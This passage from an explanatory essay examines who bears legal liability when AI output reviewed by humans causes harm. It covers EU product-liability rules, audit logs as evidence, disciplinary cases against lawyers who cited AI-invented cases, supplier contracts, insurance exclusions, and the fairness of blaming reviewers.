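Even if none of these applies, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulties in proving them. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A missing log can count as a breach of a safety rule if the law required the product to be able to keep one. For medical devices, though, the AI Act's logging rules don't apply until August 2028. The hospital may also hold the most useful logs, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

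Human review doesn't protect the manufacturer from the patient's claim. Under Article 13, a mistake by someone else, such as the doctor, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can't limit that amount by contract either. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, if national law allows.

The new directive may not cover a model's wrong advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a health column's wrong advice, to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that "this is probably reflux" is only information. The patient probably has the better argument, because the new directive expressly covers AI systems and the wrong advice results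 from running the software, but no court has decided this yet.

The directive doesn't help anyone in the audit example. Only natural persons can claim under it, so the company and the bank can't. The investor may be a natural person, but she lost only money, and the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data but not purely financial loss.

Many member states are late in writing the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had not introduced a government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a state passes its law, patients there generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company,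 though they may have a claim against the state.

National laws may also differ, although the directive is supposed to prevent this. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients to use the presumptions.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims. The directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A patient who sues a hospital, or a company that sues its auditor, therefore still depends on national law.

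### Audit trails as evidence

Suppose the company sues its auditor, and the log records that the partner opened the model's contract summary at 16:12:03 and approved it four seconds later, too soon to have read it. Without the log, she could have testified that she reviewed the summary carefully, and the company would have had trouble proving otherwise.

The court may also draw the wrong conclusion from the log. The partner might have read a printed copy that morning, but she would need other evidence of this, such as a note with her questions. A log could help her by showing that she had the contract open for 40 minutes and asked the senior auditor about clause 14, although an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

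Courts accept electronic records fairly readily. In American federal courts, a qualified person can certify a copy of a file by its hash instead of testifying in person. In the EU, courts presume that a time stamp from an officially approved provider is accurate and that the data has not changed since. A hash-chained log with such a stamp should therefore be hard to dismiss as forged. But these rules cover only the record's authenticity, and the court still has to decide whether the partner did her job.

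A firm's own measurements can also be used against it. If a bank plants errors and finds that its analysts catch only 30%, a claimant may use that figure to show that the bank knew its review was weak. Avoiding measurement for this reason, as a cautious lawyer might advise, is a mistake in the long run, because a firm without measurements will find it hard to show that it had good reason to rely on its review. The main danger is finding a low detection rate and doing nothing about it.

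### Decisions against lawyers

Most decisions about unchecked AI output concern lawyers, because opponents and judges can easily look up the cases they cite.

In England the leading judgment is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ayinde was suing the council for failing to provide him with temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, with a reference number that belonged to a dispute over a charity's business rates. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the claim included five fictitious citations, which the solicitors dismissed as "minor citation errors". The first judge ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators, though he couldn't establish that AI had caused the errors.

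The High Court then considered the case together with another, in which 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist. The solicitor in that case had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and so must lawyers who rely on someone else's research. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future it would ask whether they had done so.

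The court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, according to New Law Journal (2025). A lawyer is in contempt only if they know the material is false or do not honestly believe it to be true, so carelessness isn't enough. But the court thought a public rebuke alone was unlikely to be enough, and expected that referring such lawyers to their regulator would usually be right.

Discipline can be severe even without dishonesty. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) struck Abhishek Kumar off the register of foreign lawyers in its first case about AI hallucinations. He was already facing charges over a criminal conviction for employing someone who had no right to work in the UK, and his written defence included false citations from AI. When the regulator asked him to explain, he used AI again to write an email with further errors, Law Gazette reports. Nobody alleged he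 was dishonest, but the tribunal would have struck him off for the AI misconduct alone. It did not treat typing errors in his citations as misconduct.

In Ontario, the lawyer Mary Hyun-Soon Lee was suspended for six months and had to pay CA$10,000 in costs. The Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026) reports that three of the four cases in her document didn't exist, and that she then misled the court and her regulator about how she had prepared it.

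Large law firms make such mistakes too. A High Court judge criticised Pinsent Masons in May 2026 after one of its lawyers sent the court AI-generated letters with false legal information, according to City AM's *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence*. In August the solicitors' regulator issued a formal warning after 42 reports of AI misuse and fake citations.

These decisions are little guide to how a court would treat a missed refund clause or heart attack. Anyone can show that a cited case doesn't exist, and no competent lawyer would defend citing it. In a dispute over an omission, both sides would probably bring experts, who could reasonably disagree about what a competent reviewer should have noticed.

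### Contracts and insurance

An audit firm or hospital that has paid compensation may try to recover it from the company that supplied the AI. The contract between them usually determines how much it gets back. Jones and Highley expect suppliers' standard terms to exclude much of their liability, as IT consultants' terms have long done. If a firm pays £50,000 a year for a tool and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the firm can recover at most 2.5% of a £2 million loss.

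Under English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in its standard terms generally have to be reasonable. These protections may not apply to a contract with a foreign supplier. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover such losses. Without one, an NHS trust could still seek a contribution from the supplier under a 1978 statute, but only if the supplier is also liable to the patient for the same damage.

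It is also unclear which checks are the supplier's job and which are the customer's. In *The risks and rewards of AI*, Jones says that ICAEW wants this clarified for auditors and warns that independent assurance over suppliers' products may be hard to obtain. A firm can't easily negotiate responsibility for an error if neither side knows who should have tested for it.

Insurance covers some of the remaining risk, but many policies predate language models. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. A doctor or auditor with such a policy may not learn whether she is covered until after someone sues her.

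Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the American company Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. If an audit firm's policy has an exclusion like that, a client could win its case against the firm and still not get paid in full. Firms should read their policies before they adopt a tool, and tell the insurer how they use it, since British businesses must disclose material risks when they buy cover.

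### Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had little practice with.

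Applied to human review, the argument might run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone only for an error she could realistically have prevented.
2. Reviewers often can't realistically catch a model's errors.
3. Their employers and the suppliers decide which tool they use, what it shows them and how much time they have.

Therefore the blame for such errors belongs with the employers and suppliers.

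The strength of this argument depends on its second premise, which is true of some errors and false of others. An analyst with eight minutes for an alert can't search thousands of documents for a note the model left out. But Ayinde's barrister could have looked up *El Gendi* in a minute or two.

The main reply is that a signature is worth something only if someone answers for it. Investors and patients can't inspect the work themselves, so they rely on people who have something to lose if it is wrong. A reviewer who could blame the model for every mistake would have less reason to check. Reviewers can also refuse to sign work they haven't had time to review. Purolea's owner said the AI "never told" her about a rule, but few people would want a drug maker to escape responsibility for that reason.

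The threat of punishment can make a reviewer try harder, but it can't help her notice something that isn't on the page. A junior analyst who refuses to sign may lose her job. If she signs but can't catch the errors, her signature gives the public someone to blame but hardly makes the work more reliable.

Treating compensation and punishment as separate questions reduces the disagreement. English negligence law already separates them to some extent, since an NHS trust pays for its doctors' mistakes. Professional discipline is harsher on individuals, although the High Court's warning to managing partners in *Ayinde* is a step towards holding leaders responsible too.

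A fair rule would hold individuals responsible for the checks they had the time and means to make, and the firm for everything else, including an impossible workload. The signature would keep its value because the firm would always have to answer for it. The firm would also have a reason to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, since it would be liable for the ones they miss. An audit partner who sets an audit's budget could rarely use Elish's argument to defend herself, because she decides how much time the reviewers have.
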